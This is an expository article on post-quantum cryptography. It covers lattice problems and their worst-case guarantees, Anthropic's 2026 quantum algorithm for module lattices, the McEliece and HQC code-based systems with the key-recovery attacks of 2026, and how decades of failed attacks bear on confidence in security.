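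A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. The approximate shortest vector problem with factor γ is to find a nonzero lattice vector at most γ times as long as the shortest one. If the shortest has length 10 and γ is 3, any nonzero lattice vector of length 30 or less will do. In 500 dimensions, the LLL algorithm guarantees a factor of about 10⁷⁵. Cryptography relies on the problem being hard for much smaller factors, such as n^1.5 in n dimensions, which is about 11,000 when n is 500. The best known general algorithms for factors like this take exponential time.

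### SIS and LWE

In the short integer solution problem (SIS), the task is to find small whole-number coefficients, not all zero, that make a given set of random columns of n numbers add up to zero modulo q. For example, for the columns (2, 5), (3, 4), (6, 1) and (5, 2) modulo 7, the coefficients 1, 1, 0 and −1 give (0, 7), which equals (0, 0). If the coefficients could be large, elimination would solve the problem quickly. The solutions of any size form a lattice, so solving SIS means finding a short nonzero vector in it.

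SIS is enough for hash functions and signatures, while learning with errors (LWE) also gives public-key encryption. Naru News has an example with two secret numbers, a = 2 and b = 3, which also works modulo 17. The receiver publishes four equations:

2a + 3b ≈ 14, a + 4b ≈ 13, 3a + b ≈ 9, 5a + 2b ≈ 15.

The true values are 13, 14, 9 and 16, so the errors are 1, −1, 0 and −1. An attacker who ignores the errors and solves the first two equations modulo 17 gets a = 0 and b = 16.

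To send a bit, the sender adds some of the equations together. The second and third give 4a + 5b ≈ 22, or 5 modulo 17. She adds 8 to this total if the bit is 1, then sends it with the coefficients 4 and 5. The receiver knows the secret, so he computes 4a + 5b = 23, or 6 modulo 17. He reads a total of 5 as 0 because it is only 1 away from 6, and a total of 13 as 1 because it is 7 away, nearly half of 17.

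With two unknowns, an attacker can try all 289 pairs, but real systems have hundreds of unknowns. LWE is also a lattice problem. The true values (13, 14, 9, 16) form a point in a lattice, and the published values (14, 13, 9, 15) form a point close to it. The attacker has to find the lattice point nearest to the published point.

### What a worst-case guarantee adds

The Merkle–Hellman knapsack failed because its keys gave knapsacks that were much easier to solve than the hardest ones. A worst-case to average-case reduction rules out this kind of failure. For SIS and LWE, the reduction turns any algorithm that solves a noticeable fraction of random instances into one that approximates shortest vectors in every n-dimensional lattice. So if some lattices are hard for every efficient algorithm, nearly all random instances are hard too.

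Discrete logarithms have a more limited guarantee. Within one group, no exponent is much harder to find than a random one, but this doesn't help a designer choose the group. It also holds on anomalous curves, where every logarithm is easy to find. The lattice reductions cover every lattice of a given dimension, so the designer chooses only the dimension, the modulus and the size of the errors.

### Ajtai's reduction

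Miklós Ajtai found the first reduction of this kind in 1996, for SIS. It starts with long lattice vectors and uses the SIS solver to find shorter ones. A one-dimensional example shows the main step, although the problem is trivial in one dimension. In this example, the lattice is the integers, and the only vector we have so far is 100.

1. We pick random lattice points between 0 and 100, say 64, 75 and 32.
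2. We divide the interval into ten cells of length 10 and note which cells the points are in: 6, 7 and 3.
3. We give these numbers to the SIS solver with q = 10. It finds that 6 + 7 − 3 = 10, which is 0 modulo 10.
4. We combine the points in the same way, which gives 64 + 75 − 32 = 107. Subtracting the known vector leaves 7, a much shorter lattice vector.

In n dimensions, n known vectors form the edges of a slanted box, which we divide into qⁿ cells. Each random point lies in a cell identified by a column of n numbers modulo q. The new vector combines the points' positions within their cells using small integer coefficients, so it is short if the cells are small. It could be zero, but the solver is given only the cell numbers, so it can't always make this happen.

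Repeating the process shortens all n vectors. It stops working when the box is too small for lattice points to fall evenly into the cells, because the solver's input is then no longer random. By that point, the vectors are within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible set of n independent vectors. Ajtai's factor was a large power of n, and in 2004 Daniele Micciancio and Oded Regev reduced it to about n.

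### Regev's quantum reduction

Regev proved a similar theorem for LWE in 2005, but his reduction needs a quantum computer. It also repeatedly turns long lattice vectors into shorter ones, and it uses the dual lattice, which consists of the vectors whose inner product with every vector in the original lattice is a whole number.

The first half of each round is classical. It takes a point close to some dual vector w and finds w. The point's inner product with a long lattice vector v is close to the inner product of w and v, which depends linearly on w's coordinates. Modulo q, this gives an equation in those unknown coordinates with a small error. Many random vectors v give many such equations, so the LWE solver can find w.

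In the second half, the quantum computer prepares a superposition of points near the dual lattice, applies a Fourier transform and measures a shorter vector in the original lattice. To prepare the superposition, it adds noise to dual lattice vectors and then has to erase its record of which vectors it used. It can do this because the method from the first half recomputes that record from the noisy points. A classical computer would gain nothing from the method here, since it would already have the vector it started from.

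The final factor is about n/α, where α is the size of the errors as a fraction of q. With α = 1/√n, this is n^1.5. Because the reduction is quantum, even an efficient classical attack on LWE would yield only a quantum algorithm for general lattices.

Chris Peikert gave a classical reduction in 2009, but for LWE with n unknowns it required a modulus exponential in n, which makes keys very large. In 2013 Zvika Brakerski, Adeline Langlois, Peikert, Regev and Damien Stehlé found one that works with a polynomial modulus, but it bases the hardness of LWE on lattice problems in only about √n dimensions. For 1,000 unknowns, that is about 32 dimensions, where a laptop can easily find the shortest vector.

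### Why NP-hardness does not help

Lattice problems become easier as the approximation factor γ grows. The table covers the decision version, in which the shortest vector has length either at most d or more than γd, and the task is to decide which.

| Factor γ | What researchers have proved |
|---|---|
| Any constant | NP-hard, using randomised reductions |
| √(n/log n) | Not NP-hard unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses |
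| √n | In both NP and co-NP |
| About n | Hardness here would make SIS hard |
| About n^1.5 | Hardness here would make LWE with α = 1/√n hard against quantum attackers |
| 2^(O(n log log n/log n)) | Solvable in polynomial time |

Oded Goldreich and Shafi Goldwasser proved the second result in 1998 by showing how an untrusted prover can convince a sceptic that a lattice has no short vectors. The sceptic picks a random lattice point, moves it a random distance of up to γd/2, and asks the prover for the original point. If all lattice points are more than γd apart, only one is within γd/2 of the moved point, and a prover with unlimited computing power can find it. If some lattice points are within d of each other, the moved point could sometimes have come from either of two points, so the prover has to guess. After enough rounds, a lying prover almost certainly makes a mistake.

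Dorit Aharonov and Regev showed in 2004 that for approximation factors of about √n, a short written proof can replace an interactive one. The factors in cryptography are larger, so a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that LWE is hard.

### How much of the guarantee reaches real keys

The reductions also provide little assurance about keys of practical size because they are very inefficient. Sanjit Chatterjee, Neal Koblitz, Alfred Menezes and Palash Sarkar calculated in 2016 that Regev's reduction multiplies an attacker's work by about 2⁵⁰⁰ when n is 1,024. An attack that breaks LWE in 2¹²⁸ steps would therefore give a lattice algorithm that takes about 2⁶²⁸ steps. But the best known algorithms should already find the shortest vector in 1,024 dimensions in about 2³⁰⁰ steps, so the theorem does not rule out a practical attack on LWE of that size.

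Deployed schemes also don't meet the theorem's conditions. With 512 unknowns, Regev's theorem requires typical errors of about 18, while the errors in ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the standard, never exceed 3.

Small errors can help an attacker. If an error e is between −3 and 3, then

(e + 3)(e + 2)(e + 1)e(e − 1)(e − 2)(e − 3) = 0.

Each LWE equation therefore gives an exact equation of degree 7 in the secret numbers. In 2011 Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge proposed treating every product of secret numbers as a separate unknown and solving the resulting linear equations. With 512 secret numbers, the method needs about 2⁵¹ equations, but an ML-KEM-512 public key provides only 512.

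Hu's subexponential algorithm of September 2026 is also consistent with Regev's theorem. It works with a polynomial modulus if the errors grow more slowly than any power of n, but such errors are too small for the theorem to apply. It also works with larger errors if the modulus grows faster than any polynomial, but the theorem then relies only on the hardness of much looser approximations.

Designers therefore choose key sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks need, as they do for RSA. Micciancio and Regev see the worst-case guarantee as evidence that the design has no fundamental flaw. I think that describes its value correctly. The theorem rules out a mistake like Merkle and Hellman's, but designers can't use it to determine whether 512 unknowns are enough.

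### Structured lattices

An unstructured LWE key with 1,000 unknowns and 1,000 equations has a million coefficients. Structured lattices reduce this to about a thousand by using polynomials. In a power-of-two cyclotomic ring of degree n, where n is a power of two, we multiply polynomials and replace xⁿ with −1. With n = 4, multiplying 1 + 2x + 3x³ by x gives −3 + x + 2x². Repeating this gives four rows of coefficients:

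(1, 2, 0, 3), (−3, 1, 2, 0), (0, −3, 1, 2), (−2, 0, −3, 1).

The first row determines the others, so a key needs only that row. Ring-LWE uses single polynomials, while Module-LWE uses small tables of them. The rank k is the number of polynomials in the secret. ML-KEM always uses n = 256, with k = 2, 3 or 4.

Structured lattices allow much smaller public keys, even though unstructured schemes can generate most of their coefficients from a short seed. ML-KEM-768 has a public key of 1,184 bytes, compared with 15,632 bytes for FrodoKEM-976, an unstructured scheme with the same security target.

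But the worst-case guarantees are narrower. In 2010 Vadim Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev based the hardness of Ring-LWE on problems in ideal lattices, which contain every such rotation of each of their vectors. Langlois and Stehlé later based the hardness of Module-LWE on problems in module lattices, whose vectors consist of k polynomials. If the problems were easy in these structured lattices, the theorems would guarantee nothing, even if the same problems were hard in general lattices.

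Ronald Cramer, Léo Ducas and Benjamin Wesolowski showed in 2017 that ideal lattices are easier for quantum computers, at least for loose approximations. Their polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of about 2^√n, ignoring logarithmic terms in the exponent. For general lattices, known polynomial-time algorithms achieve only factors close to 2ⁿ. In the simplest case, the ideal lattice consists of all multiples of one polynomial. A quantum computer finds such a polynomial, usually a long one, and the algorithm then shortens it by multiplying it by units, which are elements with an inverse in the ring. This did not break Ring-LWE, because a factor of 2^√n is too large and the reduction shows only that breaking Ring-LWE would solve ideal lattice problems, not the reverse.

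On 10 April 2024, Chen (2024) announced a much broader attack in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, claiming a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE with certain ratios of modulus to error. With Regev's reduction, it would also have approximated lattice problems to within a factor of about n^4.5 in every lattice. Eight days later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the algorithm's ninth step, and Chen withdrew the claim.

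### Anthropic's quantum algorithm

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattices, with proofs in Lean. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the results. One paper gives a quantum algorithm for module lattices of small rank over power-of-two cyclotomic rings. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time as n^(poly(k) log n), where poly(k) is a polynomial in the rank k. This is quasi-polynomial for any fixed rank. The algorithm solves some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE.

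Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical earlier attacks treat a structured lattice as if it were a general one. The new algorithm exploits the ring. It might use the fact that the even powers of x form a smaller ring of the same kind, with half the degree. A ring of degree 256 therefore contains rings of degree 128, 64 and so on. A method that worked through these log₂ n halvings and multiplied its work by n^(poly(k)) each time would have the right running time. This is only a guess based on the formula.

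The reductions for structured lattices are still valid, but they now also help an attacker. Where they apply, a quantum algorithm for Ring-LWE can also be used to find short vectors in every ideal lattice over the same ring.

### Why ML-KEM and ML-DSA are still out of reach

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. When n is 256, n^(log₂ n) contributes a factor of only 2⁶⁴. The rest comes from poly(k) and from factors that the formula leaves out.

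The table uses invented values of poly(k) to show how much it matters. It lists attack times in bits for a scheme of rank 2, ignores the omitted factors, and assumes that older attacks take 2^(n/2) steps.

| Degree n | Older attacks | New attack, poly(k) = 16 | New attack, poly(k) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 1,024 | 128 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 1,600 | 200 |
| 4,096 | 2,048 | 2,304 | 288 |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 3,136 | 392 |

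With poly(k) = 16, the new attack is better only for degrees above about 4,800, far beyond any in use. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also reach higher security levels by increasing k while keeping n at 256, which makes the new attack require much more computation because k is in the exponent. FN-DSA, another lattice signature scheme that NIST selected, instead doubles the degree from 512 to 1,024. According to the formula, this increases the computation for the new attack, measured in bits, by only about 23%, while roughly doubling it for older attacks.

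The last column shows that researchers still have reason to worry, because an improvement that reduced poly(k) to about 2, without adding large factors elsewhere, would make the attack competitive at n = 256. CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break real systems.

### Unstructured lattices and the experts' assessments

The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography, and CIRG says they strengthen the theoretical basis for unstructured lattices in particular. Apart from the slightly subexponential classical attacks that follow from the refutation of ETH, Anthropic reported finding no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices. The strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly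 the models searched for attacks, and CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they attempted and how much effort they put into each system.

In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) drew a harsher conclusion about the structured problems, writing that they "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". He wrote this just before the papers came out, but he already knew that the attack was impractical and saw no imminent danger. His disagreement with CIRG is mostly about emphasis. The asymptotic assumption has failed for quantum attackers, but the keys in use are as secure as before against every attack anyone could run. Aaronson had asked in 2022 why NIST did not accept larger keys in exchange for less structure, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

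CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum systems, because a quantum computer could break the older ones with far less computation. Breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve would take an estimated 90 million Toffoli gates, which is only about 2²⁶. Ryan likewise advises people who already use the lattice standards to change nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce mistakes.

Martin reports that about 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare's network now uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older algorithm. That algorithm is normally a 256-bit elliptic curve, so if the reported weakness in such curves is serious, these connections depend mainly on ML-KEM. CIRG recommends using the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. Otto (2026) notes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*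 that NIST has already chosen HQC as a backup for ML-KEM. HQC's security depends on error-correcting codes instead of lattices.

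## Decoding random codes and the McEliece system

An error-correcting code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair transmission errors. Robert McEliece built a public-key system from such codes in 1978, the year RSA was published. An eavesdropper on this system faces a problem similar to learning with errors, except that the modulus is 2 and the errors are rare instead of small.

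### Codes and syndromes

A linear code is the set of n-bit words that pass a list of parity checks. Each check requires the bits at certain positions to add up to 0, where 1 + 1 = 0. The seven-bit Hamming code has three checks, on positions {4, 5, 6, 7}, {2, 3, 6, 7} and {1, 3, 5, 7}. The three checks leave four bits free, so the code has 2⁴ codewords and its dimension k is 4.

The word 0110011 passes all three checks. If an error flips the fifth bit, the receiver gets 0110111, and the checks give 1, 0 and 1. These results form the syndrome, which depends only on the error because every codeword gives zeros. In the Hamming code, the syndrome of a single error is its position written in binary, and 101 is binary for 5.

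Nobody knows a similar shortcut when the checks are chosen at random and there are many errors. The decoding problem is to find at most t error positions that produce a given syndrome. Elwyn Berlekamp, McEliece and Henk van Tilborg proved in 1978 that its yes-or-no version is NP-complete, though this concerns only the worst case.

### McEliece's system

The receiver's secret is a binary Goppa code. She chooses one by picking n different elements a₁, …, aₙ of the field with 2ᵐ elements and a polynomial g of degree t. A word c₁…cₙ belongs to the code if the sum of the fractions cᵢ/(X − aᵢ) is 0 modulo g(X). This condition amounts to at most mt parity checks. Anyone who knows the aᵢ and g can quickly correct t errors.

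The receiver writes k independent codewords as the rows of a generator matrix, mixes the rows, shuffles the columns and publishes the result. The sender adds up the rows selected by the 1s in his k-bit message, then flips t random bits. To recover the message, the receiver undoes the shuffle, corrects the errors and reverses the row mixing.

*On the matrix code of quadratic relationships for a Goppa code* (2023) explains that a security proof for the system needs two assumptions. The decoding assumption is that random codes are hard to decode with as many errors as the system uses. The disguise assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the public matrix from a random one. These are enough because an attacker who can read messages would contradict one of them. If she still succeeds when given a random matrix in place of the public key, she can decode random codes. If she fails,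 her failure distinguishes the random matrix from the public one.

### Information-set decoding

Eugene Prange's 1962 method tests the decoding assumption directly. It looks for positions without errors:

1. Choose k positions at random whose bits determine the rest of a codeword.
2. Assume that they contain no errors, and compute the codeword that agrees with the received word there.
3. If this codeword differs from the received word in at most t positions, stop. Otherwise, choose again.

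Suppose the received word is 0110111 and t = 1. Positions 1 to 4 contain 0110, and the checks determine that the other bits are 011. The resulting codeword, 0110011, differs from the received word in one position, so it is the right one. If the attacker instead picks positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, which include the error, the resulting codeword is 1111111. It differs from the received word in two positions, so the attacker rejects it.

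An attempt succeeds if all t errors are among the other n − k positions. Each error falls there with probability about 1 − k/n, so the attack needs about (1/(1 − k/n))ᵗ attempts. McEliece proposed n = 1024, k = 524 and t = 50, for which the exact formula gives about 2⁵⁴ attempts. The smallest version of Classic McEliece, the main modern design, has n = 3488, k = 2720 and t = 64, which gives about 2¹⁴³ attempts.

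Later methods allow a few errors in the chosen positions. In 1989 Jacques Stern split these positions into two halves, listed the possible error patterns in each, and searched for pairs that match on part of the syndrome. Alexander May, Alexander Meurer and Enrico Thomae (2011) split the error pattern into two overlapping patterns, which gives many ways to find the same solution. Anja Becker, Antoine Joux, May and Meurer (2012) improved on this by letting the two patterns contain extra errors that cancel.

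These improvements matter most when the number of errors, t, is a fixed fraction of n. For the hardest random codes, they reduced the running time from about 2^(0.121n) for Prange's method to 2^(0.102n). McEliece's system uses fewer errors, about (n − k)/log₂ n. Canto Torres and Sendrier showed in 2016 that with so few errors, all the main variants take 2^((c + o(1))t) steps, with the same constant c = log₂(1/(1 − k/n)) as Prange's method. Searching for a few errors in the chosen positions makes each attempt more likely to succeed, but the extra work leaves a net gain too small to change c. Randriam (2024), in *Structural analysis of McEliece asymptotically better than generic decoding*, observed that six decades of papers had improved only the o(1) term.

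Improvements in that term can still matter in practice. In 2008 Daniel Bernstein, Tanja Lange and Christiane Peters refined Stern's method and estimated that it could decrypt a message encrypted with McEliece's original parameters in 1,400 days on one four-core processor, or in a week on 200 of them. They then decrypted such a message on a cluster.

Users could respond with moderately larger keys. With the original parameters, a public key in compact form takes 262,000 bits. For 80 bits of security after the attack, *McEliece-type Cryptosystems over Quasi-cyclic Codes* (2018) lists a code with n = 1632 and a key of 460,647 bits. The key grows roughly as n² while the bits of security grow only as n/log n, so doubling the bits of security requires a key more than four times as large. The smallest Classic McEliece key is 261,120 bytes, with ciphertexts of only 96 bytes, while an ML-KEM-512 key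 is 800 bytes.

A quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm to search for an error-free set, which halves the exponent. Fernandez (2026), in *Beyond LWE*, estimates that this would take about 2¹⁰¹ logical gates for the smallest version.

### Variants that exposed their codes

Large keys led designers to try other codes. Harald Niederreiter proposed generalised Reed–Solomon codes, which work over a larger field, in 1986. Each codeword lists the values of a polynomial of degree less than k at secret points, multiplied by secret constants. Vladimir Sidelnikov and Sergey Shestakov recovered the secrets in 1992. An attacker can combine rows of the public matrix to get a codeword that is zero at any k − 1 positions she chooses. Its polynomial can have no other roots because its degree is less than k. She takes two such codewords that share k − 2 zeros and divides one by the other, entry by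 entry. The secret constants and the shared factors cancel, leaving a fixed multiple of (x − a)/(x − b) at each point x, where a and b are the roots that the two polynomials don't share. She can work out the points from enough of these ratios.

A binary Goppa code consists of the words of a generalised Reed–Solomon code whose entries are all 0 or 1. This restriction defeats the attack because the polynomials that define these words can have many more roots than the attacker can choose.

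Sidelnikov proposed using Reed–Muller codes in 1994. Their codewords are the truth tables of low-degree polynomials in several yes-or-no variables. The codewords with the fewest 1s come from products of linear factors. In 2007, Lorenz Minder and Amin Shokrollahi found a way to remove these factors one at a time until only linear polynomials were left, which made the secret shuffle easy to find. Their attack broke a proposed key with n = 2048 in about an hour on an ordinary PC. *A Polynomial-Time Attack on the McEliece Cryptosystem on Elliptic Codes* (2026) extended earlier attacks on codes built from elliptic curves.

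### Recognising a Goppa code

Goppa codes survived these attacks, and for decades they seemed indistinguishable from random codes. In 2011, Faugère, Gauthier-Umaña and colleagues found the first exception, for high-rate codes, in *A Distinguisher for High Rate McEliece Cryptosystems*. Later work explained this exception by multiplying codewords position by position. For a Reed–Solomon code of dimension k, this multiplies polynomials of degree at most k − 1, so the products have degree at most 2k − 2 and span a space of dimension 2k − 1. For a random code of dimension k, the products usually span k(k + 1)/2 dimensions if the codewords are long enough. With k = 10, the products span 19 dimensions for the Reed–Solomon code and usually 55 for the random code.

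The parity checks of a Goppa code have a weaker form of this structure. The smallest Classic McEliece code has 768 checks, whose products could span up to 295,296 dimensions if its words were long enough, but they have only 3,488 bits. The products therefore fill the whole space whether or not the code is random, so the test works only for codes with very few checks relative to their length.

*The syzygy distinguisher* (2024), by Hugues Randriambololona (the full name of Randriam), removed this limit. A column of a four-row Reed–Solomon matrix has entries proportional to 1, a, a² and a³. If we call them x₀, x₁, x₂ and x₃, they satisfy

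x₀x₂ − x₁² = 0, x₀x₃ − x₁x₂ = 0 and x₁x₃ − x₂² = 0.

These equations are related. Multiplying the first expression by x₂, the second by −x₁ and the third by x₀ gives three products that add up to zero for any values of the variables. Such a relation is called a syzygy, and structured codes have more of them than random ones. Counting syzygies distinguishes Goppa codes from random codes in time subexponential in t, but it still required far too much computation at real key sizes.

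A distinguisher refutes the disguise assumption, so the security proof no longer applies. It does not decrypt the message, because it only confirms what everyone already knows, that a McEliece public key comes from a Goppa code. But it also shows that some of the hidden structure is visible, which may help an attacker find the rest. *A Distinguisher-Based Attack on a Variant of McEliece's Cryptosystem* (2012) had already turned the product test into an attack on a disguised Reed–Solomon system.

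### The attacks of 2026

Until recently, the best way to recover a Classic McEliece secret key took more than 2³⁰⁰⁰ operations, according to Fernandez, so designers considered only information-set decoding when setting key sizes. On 23 June 2026, the Classic McEliece Team's *Notes on recent speculation that a mceliece348864 key-recovery attack* responded to a suggestion that recovering a key for the smallest version would take 2⁶¹⁰ operations. The team recalled a long history of enthusiastic papers about algebraic attacks, including one from 2002 that called its methods an important threat to AES.

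Less than seven weeks later, Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues (2026), in *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem*, proved that a classical algorithm can distinguish McEliece public keys from random matrices in quasi-polynomial time, n^(O(log n)). They found it after failing to build a system for searching a database privately. The algorithm sets aside one column of the public matrix and looks for polynomials that vanish at all the others. For a Goppa code, the entries of each column are, up to scaling, polynomials in a single hidden number. Substituting them gives a polynomial in one variable, which can have only a limited number of roots unless it is zero everywhere. If the other columns give it enough roots, it must therefore also vanish at the missing column, whereas for a random matrix the polynomial found usually doesn't vanish there.

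The disguise assumption is therefore false asymptotically. Ghoshal and colleagues also described a quasi-polynomial attack that decrypts messages, but it relies on unproven assumptions. These methods depend on the Goppa structure, so they don't affect the decoding assumption.

*Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes* (Vedenev, 2026) uses the polynomials to recover secret keys. One version of the attack reconstructs a full Reed–Solomon code with the same secret points, then applies Sidelnikov and Shestakov's 1992 method. In *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack*, Apon (2026) objected that equations Vedenev had treated as independent were not. Vedenev revised the attack and says the objection no longer applies. The revised estimate for Classic McEliece is 2⁹⁰ to 2¹⁰¹ bit operations, depending on the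 version and how the equations are solved.

That estimate leaves out memory access, which could account for most of the work. Saarinen (2026), in *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece*, also left it out but made more cautious assumptions about the arithmetic, and got 2¹²⁷ for the smallest version and up to 2¹⁴⁵ for the others. These figures are below NIST's reference levels for the security the designers claimed. Fernandez reports estimates by Weis that one run of the main computation would take 2⁸⁹ to 2⁹⁸ operations if memory access is ignored, and 2¹¹⁷ to 2¹²⁸ if it is counted by the Classic McEliece designers' rule. A run would need at least 100 terabytes, and recovering a key might take more than a thousand runs.

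Nobody has recovered a key of the size used in Classic McEliece. Researchers have tested the assumptions behind the lowest estimates of the computation an attack needs, but only on systems with at most about 10⁷ unknowns, while a full-size attack has 2³⁸ or more. They have recovered small keys quickly. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, recovered 94 challenge keys published by the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Chai and Fan (2026), in *Packing Stern into L2*, then used about 200 GPU-hours to recover one from a code with 153 parity checks, far fewer than the 768 in the smallest Classic McEliece code. Their attack spends nearly all its time finding codewords with few 1s by a version of Stern's method, then uses algebra to extract the key.

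### Standards and HQC

In June 2026 the international standards body ISO (2026) added Classic McEliece to its encryption standard, except for the smallest version. *The McEliece cryptosystem* records that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had listed the system among its "most conservative choices" in 2021. On 29 September 2026 the BSI advised against using the system in new products. It saw no practical attack on the versions it recommends, but now recommends them only in combination with an older algorithm. This seems reasonable, since the system's estimated security against key recovery had fallen by hundreds of bits in one summer.

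NIST had already chosen HQC over Classic McEliece in March 2025. According to PQShield's *NIST selects HQC for Standardization*, NIST preferred HQC for its more stable security analysis and its well-understood rate of decryption failures.

HQC doesn't hide a code, so it doesn't need the disguise assumption. It uses polynomials with coefficients 0 and 1, in which xⁿ is replaced with 1. The receiver picks two secret polynomials a and b with few terms and publishes a random h together with s = a + hb. The sender encodes his message as a word w of a public error-correcting code, picks polynomials r₁, r₂ and e with few terms, and sends

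u = r₁ + hr₂ and v = w + sr₂ + e.

The receiver computes v + ub. The terms containing h cancel, leaving w + ar₂ + br₁ + e. Everything after w comes from polynomials with few nonzero coefficients, so it acts as a limited number of errors, which the public code can almost always correct. An eavesdropper, who doesn't know a and b, has to decode a random-looking code.

HQC's code is not completely random, because each parity check is a rotation of another. This symmetry keeps the public key to about 2,200 bytes, but Fernandez compares it to the symmetry of ideal lattices and thinks it needs watching. The BSI says the 2026 attacks on Goppa codes do not affect HQC. After Anthropic's lattice results in November, CIRG urged NIST to prioritise standards for more systems with diverse designs, even if they are less efficient. The HQC standard was still unfinished on 4 December, according to Bureaucracy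 Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026).

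## What decades of failed attacks show

Since nobody can prove that these problems are hard, confidence in them comes mostly from a long record of failed attacks. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, has said that human failure was the main evidence. The argument from this record has three stated premises:

1. Many able people have looked for an efficient algorithm.
2. They had good reasons to find one, such as fame, money or access to other people's secrets.
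3. Anyone who succeeded would have published the result.

The conclusion that the problem is probably hard also depends on the unstated premise that able people would probably have found an efficient algorithm if one existed.

### A Bayesian version

Suppose we initially give an efficient attack a 50% chance of existing, and that if one exists, researchers have a 5% chance of finding it each year. The chance that they miss it for ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If no attack exists, they are certain to find nothing. After ten years without a break, the probability that an attack exists is therefore 0.60/(0.60 + 1), or about 37%. After 45 years, roughly the age of RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, it is about 9%.

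Suppose much better searchers raise the discovery rate a hundredfold, so that one year of searching equals a century at the old rate. The table shows the results for several invented discovery rates, each starting from even odds.

| Yearly chance of discovery, if an attack exists | Probability that one exists after 10 years | After 45 years | Risk of a break in year 46, old rate | Risk in year 46, hundredfold rate |
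|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 49% | 0.05% | 5% |
| 1% | 47% | 39% | 0.4% | 25% |
| 5% | 37% | 9% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.004% | 0.0009% | 0.004% |

At the old rate, next year's risk is below 1% in every row, so it matters little to users which row is right. At the new rate, the risk could be from almost zero to 25%, depending on the row. The 45 years of searching so far equal less than six months at the new rate, so the record is reassuring only if the old search was already good enough to find most attacks.

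The calculation assumes that the discovery rate is constant. But researchers may keep trying the same ideas, in which case the later years add little evidence. A new idea can also make an old problem suddenly easier. A hundred times as much searching of the same kind might not find attacks a hundred times as fast.

The starting probability matters too. Brown (2021), in *Layering diverse cryptography to lower future secret attack risks*, estimated the risk of future and secret attacks by assuming that every system is breakable and that more searching makes a break more likely. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, objected that this model is hard to test, because one can always say that an unbroken system has not had enough attention. In the example above, someone who started out certain that an attack exists would still be certain after any number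 of failures.

### How often new systems break

About half of new designs have been broken. Bernstein examined the 69 systems that NIST accepted as complete submissions to its post-quantum competition in 2017. He counted a system as broken if a published attack made its smallest version easier to break than AES-128, and he counted unclear cases as unbroken.

| Group | Systems | Broken by November 2023 |
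|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Of those, chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |
| Of those, rejected by NIST | 20 | 2 (10%) |

The systems that NIST chose did worse than the ones it rejected. Bernstein calculated that choosing at random would have produced a result this bad less than 1% of the time. But this calculation treats the breaks as independent, and they were not. Of the ten chosen systems that were broken, four relied on similar codes and were broken together, and two others were broken by a single attack, so the ten breaks came from about six separate discoveries.

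One explanation Bernstein considers is that NIST favoured fast systems and that fast systems tend to be weaker. Another is that researchers concentrated on the systems NIST had chosen. In that case, some of the 18 rejected systems that are still unbroken may have survived only because few people attacked them.

These figures are for whole cryptosystems, which can fail even if the underlying problem is hard. The attacks on the two broken systems in the last row, for example, exploited how those systems used hash functions. The figures also leave out breaks that nobody has found or published.

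The next table gives the time from proposal to break for some notable systems and assumptions.

| System or assumption | Proposed | Break | Years | Kind of break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle–Hellman knapsack | 1978 | 1982 | 4 | practical |
| HAWK signatures | 2022 | 2026 | 4 | practical only for the smallest version |
| Niederreiter's system with Reed–Solomon codes | 1986 | 1992 | 6 | practical |
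| SIKE key exchange | 2011 | 2022 | 11 | practical |
| Chor–Rivest knapsack | 1984 | 1998 | 14 | practical |
| Rainbow signatures | 2005 | 2022 | 17 | practical |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 1999 | 2026 | 27 | asymptotic |
| Small-characteristic discrete logarithms need L[1/3] time | 1984 | 2013 | 29 | asymptotic, then practical |
| Disguised Goppa codes look random | 1978 | 2026 | 48 | asymptotic |

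SIKE, which relied on hidden maps between elliptic curves, fell to an attack that broke its smallest version in about ten minutes on one processor core. Rainbow, which relied on systems of quadratic equations, fell to an attack that recovered a key in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

Since the table lists only failures, we can't use it to estimate what fraction of old assumptions will fail. It does show that there is no age at which an assumption becomes safe. Official approval doesn't guarantee safety either. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) gives the example of SFLASH, a signature scheme that a European project standardised in 2003 and researchers completely broke in 2007.

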